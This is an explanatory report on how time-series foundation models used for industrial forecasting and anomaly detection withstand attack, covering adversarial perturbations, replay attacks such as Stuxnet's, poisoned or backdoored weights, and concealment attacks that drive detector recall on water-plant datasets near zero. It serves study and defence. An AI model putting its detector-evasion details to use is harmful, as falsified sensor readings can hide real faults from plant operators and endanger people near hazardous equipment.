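# Adversarial robustness of time-series foundation models in industrial control and monitoring

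## What are time-series foundation models, and what does robustness mean for them?

A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained on many kinds of time series, from electricity demand to web traffic, so that it can forecast series it was not trained on. A time series is a list of measurements in order of time. In industry, the measurements usually come from a sensor, such as one that records pipeline pressure, turbine bearing temperature or battery cell voltage. Companies want these models because fitting a forecaster to every sensor is slow. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur et al., 2025) explains that classical statistical methods need a separate set of parameters for each series, and that the deep-learning forecasters that followed need a separate network for each dataset. An engineer can instead download a foundation model, give it recent readings and get a forecast without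 training it on the new data source. This is called zero-shot use.

Adversarial robustness is such a model's ability to keep giving usable output while someone tries to make it fail. In a plant, robustness also has to cover equipment faults, because a corroded sensor can give a model false readings as easily as an intruder can.

Time-series foundation models do well on ordinary data. In the extended *Chronos-2* paper, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) tested Amazon's model zero-shot on 100 forecasting tasks. They scored each method by its average percentage improvement over a forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle, and Chronos-2 scored 11.8 percentage points higher than the best method trained for the individual tasks. Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, are more reserved about transformers,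 the network design behind most of these models. They cite studies in which simple linear models beat many transformers on strongly seasonal data. All of these studies compare accuracy, so they don't measure how well a model withstands tampering.

### How readings enter the model

A time-series foundation model receives only the latest stretch of readings, called the context window. The page for Amazon's *Chronos-2* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives a maximum window of 512 readings for the first Chronos models and 8,192 for Chronos-2. For a pipeline pressure sensor that sends one reading a second, those windows cover about eight and a half minutes and two and a quarter hours, so neither would include the start of a slow fault that began yesterday.

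The model then scales the readings so that series as different as pipeline pressures and page views fall in a common range. The usual formula is (x − m)/s, where x is the reading, m a centre and s a measure of size or spread. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Google's TimesFM, uses the mean and standard deviation of the first block of readings in the window. Chronos-2 uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole window, then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large values. A reading 10 standard deviations above the mean enters the network as 3.0, and one 100 standard deviations above it enters as 5.3.

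That step limits the extreme reading itself, but not its effect on the mean and standard deviation, which are computed from the same window. Suppose 512 readings scatter around 80 bar with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a glitch turns one of them into 100. The window's standard deviation roughly doubles, to 1.01, so every real fluctuation reaches the network at about half its former size. In a window of 8,192 readings, the same glitch would raise the standard deviation only to 0.55.

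After scaling, the series must be converted into tokens, the units a transformer processes. The first Chronos model (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024, *Chronos*) divided each reading by *s*, the average absolute value in the window, and rounded the result to one of 4,094 evenly spaced bins between −15 and +15. Each bin then served as a word in a vocabulary, as in a language model. In the original units, the bins are 30*s*/4,093 apart. For a signal near 80 bar, that is about 0.59 bar, slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.5 bar in the example above. A change smaller than one bin tends either to disappear or to become a full-bin step. A great many industrial signals have a large mean and small variation. The paper acknowledges that such signals lose precision and suggests standardising them first.

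Most later models group readings into patches instead. TimesFM cuts the window into blocks of 32 consecutive readings, and a small network turns each block into one token. This saves computing time and avoids rounding, but a single altered reading changes the token for its whole block.

Chronos-2 handles missing data by flagging every reading as present or missing and filling the missing ones with zeros. Moirai 2.0, a model from Salesforce, does something similar, and Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) hid half of the patches at random during training to make it tolerate gaps. The flag helps when a sensor stops transmitting, but not when a broken sensor keeps sending the same plausible value, because the model has no sign that the value is false.

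### How a forecast comes out

The transformer relates the tokens to one another through attention, which weighs how much each part of the window should count for each prediction. The next step differs between models, and this affects how errors spread.

The original TimesFM reads patches of 32 values and outputs patches of 128. In an example from Das and colleagues, it extends a series of 256 values by another 256. It forecasts values 257 to 384, appends them to its input, and then forecasts values 385 to 512. With output patches of only 32 values, this would take eight rounds instead of two. Each round after the first uses earlier forecasts as input, including any errors in them. Chronos-2 and the latest TimesFM produce the whole forecast in one pass. A false reading in the input window still affects the whole forecast, but the resulting errors are not fed back into the model.

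Few current models forecast just a single number. The first Chronos samples many possible futures from its predicted probabilities, and their spread shows the uncertainty. Newer models output quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that the true reading is predicted to stay below nine times in ten. In training, the penalty for quantile q is q(y − ŷ) if the true value y is above the forecast ŷ, and (1 − q)(ŷ − y) if it is below. For q = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 for a forecast 1 bar too low and 0.1 for one 1 bar too high, which pushes the forecast up until about nine outcomes in ten fall below it. Moirai 2.0 outputs nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and Chronos-2 outputs 21, from 0.01 to 0.99.

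### The main models

Google released the third generation of TimesFM on August 31, 2026. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a model with 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks. Its licence bars commercial and production use of the public weights (van Weelie, *Google releases TimesFM-3*, 2026), so a plant that runs TimesFM from downloaded weights is more likely to be using version 2.5. Chronos-2, from October 2025, has 120 million parameters and runs on an ordinary processor. Moirai 2.0, from August 2025, has 11.4 million parameters (Yu, Peeperkorn and colleagues, *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting*, 2025). Moirai's developers found it more accurate than a predecessor thirty times its size.

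Time-MoE instead turns each reading into its own token and sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, or experts, so only part of the model runs at a time. *Time-MoE* (2024) presents this as a way to build models that would otherwise need too much computation to run, and *UniCA* (2025) gives the largest version as 2.4 billion parameters, of which 1.1 billion are active at a time. UniTS, from researchers at Harvard and MIT, uses one set of weights for forecasting, classification, filling gaps and detecting anomalies. TabPFN-TS, which Hoo, Müller and colleagues describe in *From Tables to Time* (2025), reuses a model built for tables. Each moment becomes a row of simple features such as the time of day, and the model forecasts by filling in an empty column. The latest version, TabPFN-TS-3, dates from May 2026.

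Whether a model forecasts each series alone or uses related series together affects its security. Moirai 2.0, Time-MoE and every TimesFM up to 2.5 forecast each series alone. Given a pressure, a flow and a pump speed, they make three separate forecasts, so they cannot use the flow to detect an implausible pressure. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 can use related series in each forecast. This should make some false readings easier to detect, since an attacker would have to keep several sensors consistent, but it also means that one corrupted sensor could distort the forecasts for uncorrupted ones. Only measurement can show which effect is larger.

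### From forecast to alarm

An anomaly detector raises an alarm when readings depart from the patterns it has learned. Any forecaster can be used as one by forecasting the next reading and comparing it with the actual reading. The difference is the residual, and a large residual means that something has changed in the equipment, the sensor or the data link.

Suppose the forecast is 80.0 bar and residuals in normal operation have a standard deviation of 0.5 bar. If the alarm limit is three standard deviations, readings between 78.5 and 81.5 bar raise no alarm. A reading of 81.0 bar has a residual of 1.0 bar, or two standard deviations, so it falls within the limit, while a reading of 82.0 bar is four standard deviations from the forecast and triggers the alarm.

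Setting the limits at three standard deviations is a compromise. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of healthy readings fall outside the limits, which at one reading a second makes about 233 false alarms a day. Operators would soon ignore such a detector. An engineer can reduce false alarms by raising the limit or requiring several breaches in a row, but the detector will then respond more slowly or miss more faults.

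Detectors that monitor several sensors usually pool the residuals into one number. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) uses the standard form, g = zᵀΣ⁻¹z, where z is the list of residuals and Σ describes how much each one varies and how they vary together. An alarm sounds when g exceeds a threshold chosen to give an acceptable false-alarm rate. For the single pressure sensor, g is the squared number of standard deviations, which is 4 for the reading of 81.0 and 16 for 82.0, against a threshold of 9. However, pooling can miss a deviation that a single-sensor test would catch. Five independent sensors need a threshold of about 18.2 to keep the same false-alarm rate. If four of them match their forecasts exactly and the fifth reads 82.0, g is still 16, which is now too low to trigger the alarm.

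Anand and colleagues use TimesFM in this way as a second detector, alongside one built on equations for the plant. During a warm-up period, the model collects enough readings to forecast from. The system then estimates Σ from a clean stretch of data and starts monitoring. The clean stretch is necessary because the model's own quantiles are often too coarse to serve as alarm limits. The band between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles of Moirai 2.0 or TimesFM-3 should contain only 80% of healthy readings, so using it directly would flag one in five. However, someone has to know that the data used to estimate Σ was clean.

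A deeper weakness is that the forecast and the reading it is compared with both come from the same sensor. If a transmitter drifts upward by 0.01 bar a minute, each forecast starts from readings that have already drifted, so each residual stays small. After a day the pressure reading is 14 bar too high, and quite possibly no residual has come near the limit of 1.5.

### Where a model sits in the plant

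Forecasts inform decisions on very different timescales. For the power grid, Za'ter and Hodge list frequency regulation in under a minute, generator scheduling, maintenance planning, and building new capacity over years. For a single piece of equipment, three uses of a forecast matter most, and the same error has different consequences in each. For example, the model might forecast 78 bar when the true pressure will be 80.

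When a forecast is used offline for maintenance advice, it goes into a report. If it is wrong, an engineer may suspect a leak that isn't there and send someone to look, which wastes an afternoon. A forecast that hides real wear is worse, but there are usually days or weeks in which an inspection or another instrument can show the fault.

When the forecast of 78 is used for live alarms, a healthy reading of 80 produces a residual of four standard deviations, and the operator gets a false alarm. If the forecast had instead followed a real and dangerous rise, there would have been no alarm. The operator has minutes to respond and can check other gauges, unless they all pass through the same compromised network.

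When a forecast feeds a controller, the controller acts on it without human review. If the model wrongly forecasts a fall in pressure, the controller speeds up the pump. Pressure rises, the higher readings enter the next context window, and the next forecast starts from a plant state that the earlier error has changed. Average error on recorded data cannot capture this feedback loop, because recorded readings do not change in response to forecasts. A forecaster that looks adequate in an offline test may therefore be unsuitable for control.

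Hazardous plants also have a protective shutdown system, whose only function is to bring the process to a safe state, for instance by closing a valve when pressure passes a fixed limit. Engineers keep it separate from ordinary control, ideally with its own sensors, logic unit and valves, because it has to work when control has failed. If the controller and the shutdown system relied on the same transmitter or the same forecast, one false reading could both drive the pressure up and suppress the shutdown. Engineers also keep its logic simple so that they can test every path through it, which nobody can do for a network of 120 million parameters. A model may read data from the shutdown system but should have no means of changing its limits or delaying a shutdown.

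### Attackers, accidents and how to measure both

A claim that a model withstands attack is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker's goal, type of access and level of knowledge.

An attacker may want to make a forecast as wrong as possible, or to steer it to a chosen value. If the target is a detector, the attacker may want to prevent alarms while something breaks, or to cause so many false alarms that the operators switch the detector off. Access means what the attacker can reach: a sensor, the network that carries its readings, the database that stores them, the training data, or the file of model weights. Studies of altered inputs usually also set a perturbation budget, which limits how many readings may change and by how much. For example, a budget might allow changes to ten readings out of 512, by at most 0.5 bar each.

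Attackers' knowledge ranges from black-box, where they see only the model's inputs and outputs, to white-box, where they have full access to its internals. White-box attacks are plausible for popular models. Hugging Face counted about 37 million downloads of Chronos-2 in one month in 2026, and anyone who downloads it has an exact copy to test attacks on. An adaptive attacker also knows about the defence and plans around it.

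An attacker can know the plant without knowing the model that monitors it. Anand and colleagues consider one attacker who knows nothing about the plant's physics and another who knows both its exact equations and the main detector. Neither knows that TimesFM is used as a second detector. This assumption favors the defender, and results that rely on it may not hold against an attacker who learns about TimesFM.

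Three kinds of problems can affect a model. We can write its forecast as f(x; θ), where x is the readings in the context window and θ is the learned weights.

Altered inputs change x, the readings the model receives. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those readings, calculated to do as much harm as possible, but cruder forgeries also work. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010 after it had sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, recorded sensor readings during normal running and played them back while it drove the machines outside their limits, so the monitoring screens showed a healthy plant. Stuxnet didn't have to deceive a forecasting model, but the same method, called a replay attack, can be used against one because it requires no knowledge of physics or machine learning and sends only readings that the plant really produced. It works best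 on equipment that runs steadily, because the readings are similar from hour to hour.

Data poisoning changes θ. An attacker tampers with the training data, or with the weights before a plant downloads them, so the model is compromised before the plant uses it. It may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. An operator that secures its own sensors is still exposed, because it had no part in the training. For example, roughly 300 billion of TimesFM's training values came from Wikipedia page-view counts (Das et al.), which a pipeline company is unlikely to audit.

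Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. It can happen without an attacker, and for industrial equipment it can be present from the first day. The datasets for the first Chronos covered energy, transport, retail, finance and similar fields, at intervals from five minutes to a year, while a vibration sensor may take thousands of readings a second. *StarEmbed* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of these models on the brightness of stars, points out that LOTSA, the archive used to train the first Moirai, contains only regularly spaced series. Sensors that report only when a value changes produce irregularly spaced ones. New valves, different crude oil or a hard winter can cause further shift later. An operator may be unable to tell such a change from an attack by looking at the residuals alone.

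Researchers measure robustness by comparing forecast errors with and without the disturbance. Relative error deviation is the change in error that an attack causes, divided by the error without the attack. The robustness ratio, which suits faults, is the error on faulted input divided by the error on clean input. If a forecaster's average error grows from 0.4 to 0.6 bar, the relative error deviation is 0.5 and the robustness ratio is 1.5. Both measures make a bad model look better than it is, because they divide by an error that is already large. A forecaster whose error grows from 2.0 to 2.2 bar has a robustness ratio of only 1.1, but it is still a worse choice for a control room than the first forecaster.

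## How far can small input changes move a forecast?

The effect of a small input change depends on the model and on how much the attacker can see. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six foundation models in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* and recorded effects ranging from almost nothing to forecast errors about fifty times their usual size. They revised the study in December 2025, but the detailed scores date from the original May version and cover an earlier generation of models: the 200-million-parameter TimesFM, the first Moirai, the first Chronos, Time-MoE, UniTS and TabPFN-TS. Moirai 2.0, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 came later.

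Every model ran as its developers released it. The eight datasets came from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark for general-purpose forecasters. They cover electricity consumption, an electricity transformer, solar output, road traffic in Seattle, weather in Jena, Germany, cloud-computing operations, retail sales and births in the United States. In the main tests, each model received 128 readings and, for most datasets, forecast the next 48. At one reading every five minutes, 128 readings would span 10 hours and 40 minutes.

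### What the attacker could change

The perturbation budget limited how many readings the attacker could alter and how much each could change. The attacker could alter 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the readings (32, 64, 96 or 128 in a window of 128). The limit on the size of each change also had four levels, from a quarter of the spread of the series to all of it. The main scores are averages over all 16 combinations.

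Scaling the attack limit to each series' spread makes it comparable across series as different as births and solar output. If spread is measured by standard deviation, an attacker could move a reading from a pressure sensor that averages 80 bar, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar, by at most 0.125 bar at the lowest attack level and 0.5 bar at the highest.

In the white-box tests, the attacker had the model's weights and could calculate the gradient, which shows how the forecast responds to a slight change in each reading. The attacker used it to adjust the readings in 300 small steps while keeping the changes within the allowed limit. In the black-box tests, the attacker saw only the forecasts. The main black-box search tried changes and kept those that made the forecast worse. A second black-box search estimated the gradient from up to 500 trial forecasts and worsened the forecasts the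 least of the three methods.

These searches pushed each forecast away from the one the model gave on clean data, on the assumption that the clean forecast was roughly right. They did not use the true future readings, which an attacker wouldn't have.

### How the study measures damage

Zhang and colleagues start from a normalised error: they add up the absolute forecast errors and divide by the sum of the absolute true values. An error of 0.10 means that the forecast is off by 10% of the average size of the series. From this they compute the relative error deviation, the change in error divided by the error without the attack. If an attack raises the error from 0.10 to 0.50, the result is (0.50 − 0.10)/0.10 = 4. A score of 0 means that the attack had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it doubled the error. Scores can also fall slightly below zero, when an altered input happens to bring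 the forecast closer to the truth. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

This score can make an inaccurate model look better than it is, as the solar data show. Time-MoE and TabPFN-TS have similar black-box scores there, 1.43 and 1.64. But Time-MoE's error on clean solar data was 0.41 and TabPFN-TS's was 0.92, so the attacks raised their errors to roughly 1.0 and 2.4. Conversely, a very accurate model can get an alarming score while its forecasts remain usable. The researchers warn about this and therefore plot the absolute error as well.

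### Which models moved most

The table gives each model's lowest and highest relative error deviation across the eight datasets, as Zhang and colleagues measured it.

| Model | White-box (gradient) attack | Black-box (trial-and-error) attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 4.0 |
| Time-MoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
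| Chronos | not run | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not run | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM has by far the worst white-box scores, averaging 33 across the datasets, against 0.9 for Moirai, the next worst. A pressure forecaster with a normal error of 0.4 bar would be wrong by 13.6 bar at a score of 33. It would be wrong by 1.3 bar at TimesFM's average black-box score of 2.2, and by 0.43 bar at UniTS's average of 0.07, which an operator could not distinguish from the normal error.

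It is unclear why TimesFM is so fragile. Feeding its own forecasts back as input cannot be the cause in the main tests, because this version produces 128 values at a time and those tests needed at most 48.

Errors this large may be less dangerous because they are easy to detect. On the solar data, TimesFM's clean error was 0.36, so a score of 48.8 implies forecasts that miss by about 18 times the average output. No solar farm can produce that much, and a simple comparison with the site's capacity would reveal the error. An attacker with a practical aim would want a forecast that is wrong but believable. The black-box attacks came closer to this, with scores that correspond to errors two to five times normal for TimesFM.

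TimesFM's lowest white-box score was 14.6, on the cloud-computing data, mainly because its clean error there was already high, at 0.91. The attacked error itself was the third largest of the eight, at about 14 times the average size of the series.

Zhang and colleagues found that the most accurate models were often the most fragile, and they describe a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their results for UniTS weaken the case for that trade-off. On clean data, UniTS had a lower error than TimesFM on the transformer dataset, matched it on traffic, weather and births, and was somewhat worse on the other four datasets. Yet input changes found by trial and error barely moved its forecasts. The researchers suggest that training on several tasks at once made UniTS steadier. This is plausible, but they compared finished models that differ in many ways and did not test the effect of the training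 method by itself.

### When a low score is misleading

Time-MoE's white-box scores make it look more robust than it is. They average 0.31, compared with 0.77 for its black-box scores, and are lower on all eight datasets. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and could run the same black-box search, so Time-MoE's true white-box score must be at least as high as its black-box score.

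The likely cause is Time-MoE's design, which routes each reading to a few of its expert sub-networks. A small change in the input can switch the route abruptly, and the gradient is a poor guide near such a switch because it describes smooth changes. Zhang and colleagues make this point but also list the design as a possible source of robustness. A design that only hinders gradient-based search would not protect a plant from an attacker who uses another method.

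The same doubt applies more strongly to Chronos and TabPFN-TS. Chronos rounds every reading to one of a fixed set of bins, which leaves no useful gradient. The researchers concluded that standard gradient attacks were impractical on both models and ran only black-box ones. Chronos's scores of 0.05 to 1.11 come from this limited search, so they are a minimum. An attacker who studied the model's structure could find stronger attacks.

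The evidence for real robustness is strongest for UniTS, because the gradient search worked on it and was a stronger attack than trial and error on all eight datasets. The gradient search still raised UniTS's error by 146% on the retail data and by 58% on the transformer data.

### Recent readings, long windows and large models

Some readings matter much more than others. Zhang and colleagues calculated how strongly each position in the input window affected the attack and counted how often each one ranked among the 25 most sensitive. The positions just before the forecast began ranked there most often. Moirai was also sensitive at certain fixed positions regardless of the dataset, perhaps because it groups readings into patches. An attacker who controls a sensor only briefly can still change the newest readings, which operators have had the least time to compare with other instruments.

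Longer windows improved accuracy on clean data but made attacks more damaging. When a gradient attack could change half the readings by up to half the spread, extending the window from 128 to 512 readings raised the error more than sevenfold. Part of that increase arose because the attacker could change 256 readings in the longer window but only 64 in the shorter one. An attacker who controls a sensor for an hour can alter only an hour of data, whatever the window's length, and a longer window might even dilute the false readings. The sevenfold figure better describes an attacker with access to the database, who can alter the whole history. The result deserves a follow-up because windows have grown much longer. Chronos-2 accepts 8,192 readings, 16 times the longest window in this comparison.

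Larger models tended to be more fragile under gradient attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra capacity gives an attacker more directions to exploit. The evidence is thin. Only four model families allowed the comparison, with two or three sizes in each, and in one of them, TimesFM, the 200-million-parameter version was more fragile than the 500-million one. The researchers attribute this to the larger version's weak performance on clean data, which lowers its relative score. Under black-box attack, size had no consistent effect.

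Short-range forecasts generally had worse scores than forecasts of 480 or 720 steps. The researchers point out that distant forecasts are less accurate anyway, so the same damage is relatively smaller. Moirai was again an exception and lost much more on the longest forecasts.

### Steering a forecast

A forecast that slopes gently towards a value chosen by an attacker is harder for an operator to recognise than a wildly wrong one, and it could lead to a specific bad decision, such as running a pump faster than the process needs. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the forecast match a chosen shape. The shapes included the clean forecast turned upside down, halved, doubled, or with a gradual drift added at either of two strengths.

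For these attacks, the error is the distance between the forecast and the attacker's chosen target shape, and the score is the fraction by which the attack reduces that distance. A score of 1 means the forecast matches the target exactly. If the clean forecast is 1.0 bar from the target on average and the attack reduces that distance to 0.2 bar, the score is 0.8.

TimesFM came close to that. Gradient attacks on it scored 0.78 and 0.80 for the two drifts and 0.58 to 0.70 for the other shapes. On Moirai, they scored 0.60 and 0.64 for the drifts. Black-box attacks, which have no access to the weights, also steered some models. They scored 0.42 to 0.63 on TimesFM, 0.38 to 0.60 on Time-MoE, and 0.37 to 0.69 on TabPFN-TS. They hardly steered Chronos or UniTS, scoring at most 0.14 on either.

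Moving only part of a forecast proved much harder. When the goal was to shift only the first or last quarter, gradient attacks on TimesFM scored under 0.3, and black-box attacks failed on every model. The researchers think this is because the models keep their forecasts smooth, which makes it hard to change one stretch without changing the stretches next to it. This is mildly good news for a plant, because a false dip timed to coincide with one valve operation would be harder to produce than a false trend.

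In one odd failure, UniTS scored about −6 when the gradient attack aimed at a single quarter of the forecast, so the forecast ended up roughly seven times as far from the target as it had started. Leaving the input unchanged would have scored 0, so a more careful search could presumably have avoided this result. The forecast still moved a long distance, but in a direction that the attacker had not chosen.

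Larger perturbation budgets helped targeted attacks only up to a point. Beyond that, the forecast overshot the chosen shape, and the scores levelled off or fell.

### How small were the changes?

Zhang and colleagues write that even small perturbations can steer these models. Whether the word "small" fits depends on the signal.

Suppose every reading from the steady pressure sensor shifts by 0.125 bar, the lowest level, while the forecast stays at 80.0 bar and the alarm limit stays at three standard deviations. At one reading a second, false alarms would rise from about 233 a day to about 307, which nobody would notice. At the highest level, 0.5 bar, somebody would surely notice the increase, because false alarms would rise to nearly 2,000 a day.

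A signal with a strong daily cycle is different because most of its standard deviation comes from the cycle. For example, if a solar panel's output follows a smooth arch for 12 hours and is zero for the other 12, its standard deviation is 39% of its noon peak. The largest budget would let an attacker make this panel report more than a third of its noon output at midnight, which is obviously false to anyone who checks the time. Averages over 16 budgets combine such obvious changes with subtle ones. The study's example plots include even larger changes, up to five times the standard deviation.

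The data also limit how far the results apply to industry. None of the eight datasets comes from an aircraft, a vehicle, or an oil and gas installation. The Seattle traffic data come from road detectors, which count vehicles but do not measure their condition. The transformer and solar data are the closest to industrial equipment, but they contain at most one reading every 10 minutes, far fewer than a vibration or pressure sensor that feeds an alarm would produce. Some samples are also small. The births data, for example, consist of a single series with 36 test windows.

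### One sensor, one false value

A live forecaster works with a sliding window. Each time a reading arrives, the oldest one drops out and the model forecasts again, so with a window of 128 readings, each reading is used in 128 successive forecasts. Most published attacks find the best alteration for each window separately, so they may raise a reading by 0.3 bar in one window and lower the same reading by 0.2 bar in the next. A sensor reports each reading only once, so an attacker at the sensor has to use the same altered value in every window that contains it.

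*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) requires p(t), the change to the reading at time t, to be the same in every window that contains that reading. This constraint matters more because forecasts are sensitive to recent readings. The false value that does the most harm when a reading is the newest in the window must stay the same as that reading becomes the second newest and then the third, even though a different value might have served the attacker better at each position.

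The team tested four small forecasting networks (FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer). None is a foundation model, and each was trained on the same dataset it was tested on. The input window and the forecast were each 96 readings long. The attacker had white-box access and could change every reading by up to 10% of its value.

On hourly data from the electricity transformer, the attacks did modest damage. Eight older attacks, adapted to obey the rule, raised the mean squared error by between 0.8% and 6.4% on average across the four networks. Su and colleagues adapted them by picking one of the conflicting changes to each reading at random, which made the attacks much weaker. Their own method looks for the single change to each reading that does the most harm across all the windows together. It raised the error by 10.9% on average and by 13.8% on TimesNet, the worst-affected network.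 On electricity consumption data, the best of the older attacks raised the error by 8.4% on average. On road traffic data, five of the eight failed to make SegRNN's forecasts any worse, and some improved them.

A 10.9% rise in error is a relative error deviation of about 0.11. The rise in absolute error, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues measured, was 6.7%, or 0.07. On data from the same kind of transformer, their gradient attacks produced deviations of 0.20 on Time-MoE, 0.58 on UniTS, 1.63 on Moirai and 32 on TimesFM.

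The one-value rule can't be credited with the whole gap, because the two studies differ in too many other ways. They used different models, and the attack by Su and colleagues took 10 steps while the other took 300. The budgets are also defined differently. Ten per cent of a reading's value is 8 bar on an 80-bar signal, which is a huge change. However, clean errors of around 0.4 on the transformer suggest that the team first standardised the data, shifting each series to a mean of zero and scaling it to a standard deviation of one. If the 10% applies to the standardised values, a typical change is about a tenth of a standard deviation, less than half the lowest level in the other study. Isolating the rule's effect would require attacking the same foundation model with the same budget, with and without the rule.

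The experiment also helps the attacker by allowing the use of future readings. To choose a change to one reading, the method uses every window that contains it, including windows that begin with that reading and continue for another 95, along with the true values that each window is supposed to forecast. With hourly data, it therefore uses readings up to 191 hours in the future, nearly eight days. Someone who rewrites a stored archive has those readings, but someone who falsifies a live sensor doesn't and would probably achieve less than 10.9%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the attacker cannot see the future but can change the same reading differently in each window.

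The one-value rule constrains an attacker most when the model forecasts at every new reading, as it does for live alarms. If an operator makes a single forecast each morning to plan the day, the attacker has only one window to falsify, and the damage could be closer to the higher scores. The rule is also weaker against an attacker who can intercept data between the database and the model and supply different values for the same reading in each forecast, although software that compared overlapping windows would detect the contradiction.

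### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who downloads a public model has an exact copy of the plant's forecaster only if the plant runs the same version of that model. Otherwise, the attack has to transfer, meaning that input changes calculated on the downloaded model must also distort the plant's forecasts.

In the December revision, Zhang and colleagues report that attacks built for one foundation model transfer poorly to others. They conclude that the attacks exploit failure modes specific to each model, rather than merely distorting the data in a way that would upset any forecaster. Weak transfer helps an operator who keeps the choice of model private or compares two unrelated models, but only if the attacker doesn't learn which models they are, for example from a supplier's brochure. Zhang and colleagues also report that adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on attacked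 examples, makes the models considerably more robust.

Su and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely too heavily on this. They calculated changes on each of their four networks in turn and tried them on the other three. Their method transferred better than older attacks, even when those attacks were allowed to break the one-value rule. Combining information from many overlapping windows seems to produce changes that are less specific to one network. However, all four networks learned from the same dataset, which may make them more alike than foundation models from different companies.

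An attacker who can query the plant's own model does not need to transfer an attack from another model. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, studied this situation for forecasters built on large language models. These forecasters are related to the foundation models above, but their networks first learned from text, and some of them read a series as a string of digits and forecast by continuing it. The researchers treated the forecaster as a black box and searched for harmful changes without using gradients. Very small changes significantly reduced accuracy across several datasets and language models. Chronos's rounding step blocks only gradient searches, so it does not block this kind of search by an attacker who can submit altered readings and watch the forecasts.

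## Can false sensor readings get past an anomaly detector?

An attacker who falsifies sensor readings can make an anomaly detector miss a real problem in the plant or raise a false alarm when the plant is healthy. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes both aims in terms of the residual, which the attacker must shrink to hide a problem or enlarge to cause a false alarm.

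Researchers usually score detectors by recall and precision. Recall is the share of abnormal readings that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged readings that are abnormal. A detector with a recall of 0.68 raises the alarm for 68% of the time that the plant is behaving abnormally. If an attacker hides an event completely, recall for that event is 0.

### Why linked sensors make hiding harder

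Hiding an event from an anomaly detector is harder than making a forecast wrong, because throughout the event the attacker has to keep the false readings consistent with everything else the detector checks.

Suppose a tank with a floor area of 2 m² takes in 3 m³ of water an hour and releases 1 m³, so its level must rise by 1 metre an hour. An attacker who wants to hide an overflow can report a steady level, but that level does not match the readings from the two flow meters. If the attacker also falsifies a flow meter, its reading may not match the activity of the pump that drives the flow, and the attacker may have no access to the pump's controller.

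Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, call this kind of agreement between sensors spatial consistency. They compare forging only some of the readings to replaying old security-camera footage of a public place, where anyone can check the weather by other means. Readings also need temporal consistency, meaning each must follow plausibly from those before it. A replayed recording may be consistent within itself but still be detectable where it joins the genuine readings.

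These links protect a plant only if the detector checks them. One that tests each sensor alone would accept the steady tank level.

### Tests on water plants, 2019 to 2021

Most of the early experiments used data from two small plants at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT purifies about five gallons of water a minute, and WADI distributes water to consumer tanks. Researchers also used BATADAL, a dataset from a simulated water network with 43 signals. Each detector had learned the behaviour of the one plant it monitored, and none was a foundation model.

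In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Erba, Taormina and colleagues attacked an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal readings. It reproduces abnormal readings badly, and a large error triggers the alarm. Their attacker sat between the plant's controllers and its supervisory computer, so the detector received false readings while the real process remained abnormal. The table compares one of their results with those of the other two teams.

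| Study | Detector and data | What the attacker controlled | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erba and colleagues | Autoencoder, WADI | 4 of 82 sensors, with full knowledge of the detector | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Erba and Tippenhauer | Pattern detector for one tank level, SWaT | That sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Erba and Tippenhauer | Rules mined from all signals, BATADAL | 4 of 43 signals | 0.47 | 0.01 |
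| Erba and Tippenhauer | Forecaster for one pressure, BATADAL | That sensor | 0.28 | 0 |
| Erba and Tippenhauer | Classifier that compares sensors with each other and over time, simulated SWaT | 2 of 3 sensors | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Jia and colleagues | Neural forecaster, SWaT | All sensors, by 1% each, with full knowledge of the detector | 0.86 | 0.53 |

Whether a replay attack evades detection depends largely on how many sensors the attacker controls. When Erba and colleagues replayed old readings on every sensor, the detector's recall fell to 0 on BATADAL and 0.07 on WADI, although this attacker knew nothing about the detector. On BATADAL, replay caused more alarms than no concealment until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 signals. The researchers conclude that replay fails below about 95% control, but their WADI results only partly fit this. Replaying three or more well-chosen sensors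 lowered recall, while replaying all the sensors on one controller left it at 0.64, close to the original 0.68.

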